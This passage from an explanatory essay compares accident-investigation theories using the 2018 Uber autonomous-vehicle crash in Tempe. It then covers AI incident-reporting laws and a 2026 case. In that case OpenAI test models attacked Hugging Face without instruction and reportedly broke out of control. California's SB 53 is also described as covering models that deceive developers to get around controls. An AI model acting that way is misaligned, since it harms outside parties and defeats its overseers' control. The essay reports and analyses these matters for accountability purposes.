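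The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object and predicted the object's path from its classification and earlier positions. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg was.

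| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two above |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Staying still |
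| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but after each change the software had no record that she had moved. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her. With 1.2 seconds left, she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency.

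The software then held back from braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 61 feet. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator when the pause began.

When the pause ended, the car still did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Instead, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

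The pause probably mattered a great deal. The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the pause began. Braking tests by the Tempe police imply that the car could stop from 44 mph in about 68 feet. Even if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to engage, full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph, which most pedestrians survive. Uber had limited its software to gentler braking.

The car had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research,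 a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that the car either avoided it or slowed considerably.

### The operator and the company

Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about six seconds until one second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its records showed no activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

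Vasquez had completed that route 73 times with the software driving. People tend to watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Improving the software could therefore make the human backup less reliable.

Uber had done little to counter this. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager. Uber did train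 its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, whom its software could not properly anticipate.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision and a lack of protection against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture (the shared attitudes and habits that determine how an organisation handles risk). It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

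The crash is strong evidence against the causal reading, because nothing in the investigation suggests that anyone at Uber wanted Herzberg hurt. It is weaker evidence against the authorship reading, because although the shifting classifications may have come from trained models, people chose the one-second pause and the rule that discarded her earlier positions.

### What each theory picks out

| Theory | What it picks out in the Tempe crash | What it suggests |
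| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason | Vasquez's distraction, and the earlier decisions that left nobody to make up for it | Restore the missing safeguards and improve management |
| Perrow | Lost tracking history, a braking pause and interfering radars, which combined within seconds | Slow the system down, or don't test it among the public |
| Leveson | Software that left emergencies to the operator, an operator who relied on the software, and managers with little feedback about either | Make clear who must brake, and give each controller the information it needs |

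The NTSB's own analysis is closest to Reason's. It repeatedly describes the second operator and Volvo's braking as layers of safety that Uber removed.

Perrow's theory helps explain why nobody could prevent the crash in the last 1.2 seconds, but not why the danger arose. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". Afterward, Uber changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and removed the one-second pause. It also simulated the crash with newer software, which started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The changes and the simulation suggest that the accident was not inevitable, though Uber's test of its own repair is not independent evidence.

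Leveson's theory explains more of the crash than the other two. The car reported no sensor or system failure, and the software followed its design, but nobody had made sure that either the car or its operator would always brake for a person in the road. Still, Leveson's emphasis on controls can make Vasquez sound like another faulty component, even though Vasquez broke a rule she knew.

### The prosecution of the operator

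The local prosecutor, who had worked with Uber before, passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She returned the case to the local prosecutor and recommended further work on what Vasquez should have been able to see.

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone. They also argued that a crash was "not a question of if but when" with no second employee in the car. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

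Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control, and that this protects the technology and its makers. She worries that the wrong person will be blamed, whereas Matthias feared that a learning machine might leave nobody responsible.

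CleanTechnica's *Uber’s Deadly 2018 Autonomous Vehicle Crash Isn’t Over Yet* (2022) applies the idea to Vasquez and claims that Uber worked out how to get prosecutors to blame her. Polk's letter neither supports nor rules out that claim.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly, because she had time to act and ignored a clear rule. But Reason suggested asking whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in that position. In less than a year before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, though it rarely checked, so it had good reason to expect that some operators would stop watching the road. That doesn't excuse Vasquez, but it makes blaming her alone hard to justify.

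### Whether no-blame inquiries let companies escape

A rule against assigning blame can protect people who are at fault. The NTSB found serious faults in Uber's management, but the agency cannot fine a company or force it to follow a recommendation. Herzberg's family could not have used the NTSB's conclusions in a suit for damages. A negligent company might suffer only bad publicity from such an inquiry.

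A private settlement and a prosecutor's decision kept Uber away from a jury, not the ban on using NTSB reports in suits for damages. The company settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported, and Polk cleared it in March 2019. The NTSB did not adopt its report until that November, and the ban does not apply to criminal trials. The slow inquiry may still have helped Uber, because the full account of its safety culture appeared after the settlement and Polk's decision.

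Courts and inquiries can also serve different purposes after the same accident. A court can order a company to pay, and a criminal court can punish it, but a settlement may end the case before the public learns much. An inquiry can publish what happened and make recommendations to people whom nobody has sued. The NTSB sent its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state motor vehicle officials. The inquest into Molly Russell's death served a similar purpose.

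Under this division, claimants may have to pay their own experts to reach conclusions that the investigators have already published, but a company has less reason to treat the investigators as its opponents in court. Uber gave the NTSB extensive data and discussed its mistakes while still changing its procedures. It went back to two operators in each car and installed a camera system that sounds an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

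### What companies must report about AI incidents

No agency like the NTSB routinely investigates AI incidents. Companies often investigate themselves, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Lawmakers in Europe and California have started by requiring companies to report certain incidents.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

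- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's detailed deadlines apply to high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

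California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

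| Law | Event | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Most other serious incidents | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

Under either law, a company may have to report an incident even if no one intended harm or gave a harmful instruction. But California's definition is so narrow that the GPT-4o update probably would not have qualified, even though it affected a very large number of people.

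The laws also do more to reveal incidents than to explain them. SB 53 requires the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, but not its causes. The European Act goes further for high-risk systems by requiring the provider to investigate, though this means the company still investigates itself first. Until the provider has told the authorities, it also may not change the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. Air crash investigators protect wreckage for the same reason.

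Reporting duties can also discourage frankness. A pilot who reports an honest mistake to NASA can gain protection from a penalty. An AI company that reports an incident may attract a regulator's attention and gain little, so it has a reason to interpret the definitions narrowly. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting the reports from public records requests, but that also makes it harder for outside researchers to learn from them.

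### Who investigates the developers

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Both companies investigated, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026). Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

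OpenAI then said it would work with the evaluator METR on a "third-party assessment of the model behavior observed during the incident". METR proposed a more demanding arrangement for serious incidents in general. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents, and independent researchers would lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish what the models did, which safeguards were active and whether the models tried to deceive anyone. METR then wants them to look for the cause in training, for example by checking whether particular training runs rewarded similar behaviour, and to ask whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause. To do this, they would need to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

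METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they varied the mix of patients in their pneumonia study. This kind of test would provide much better evidence than a company's opinion about what went wrong, but retraining a very large model is expensive. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

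METR's independence is limited because it has run pilot projects with OpenAI and other leading developers and depends on them for access. It may also benefit from its own proposal, since it would be an obvious choice to carry out the investigations. In a statement for OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He also thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in that statement, so he was hardly attacking its handling of the incident.

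The scope of an inquiry matters as much as who conducts it. OpenAI announced an assessment of how its models behaved, which does not have to cover how its managers decided to run the test. A similar inquiry in Tempe could have examined the software's classifications and missed Uber's decision to remove the second operator. NTSB investigators also relied on Uber for much of their data, but they had legal powers to demand evidence, and Uber could not decide what they investigated or whether they published their findings.
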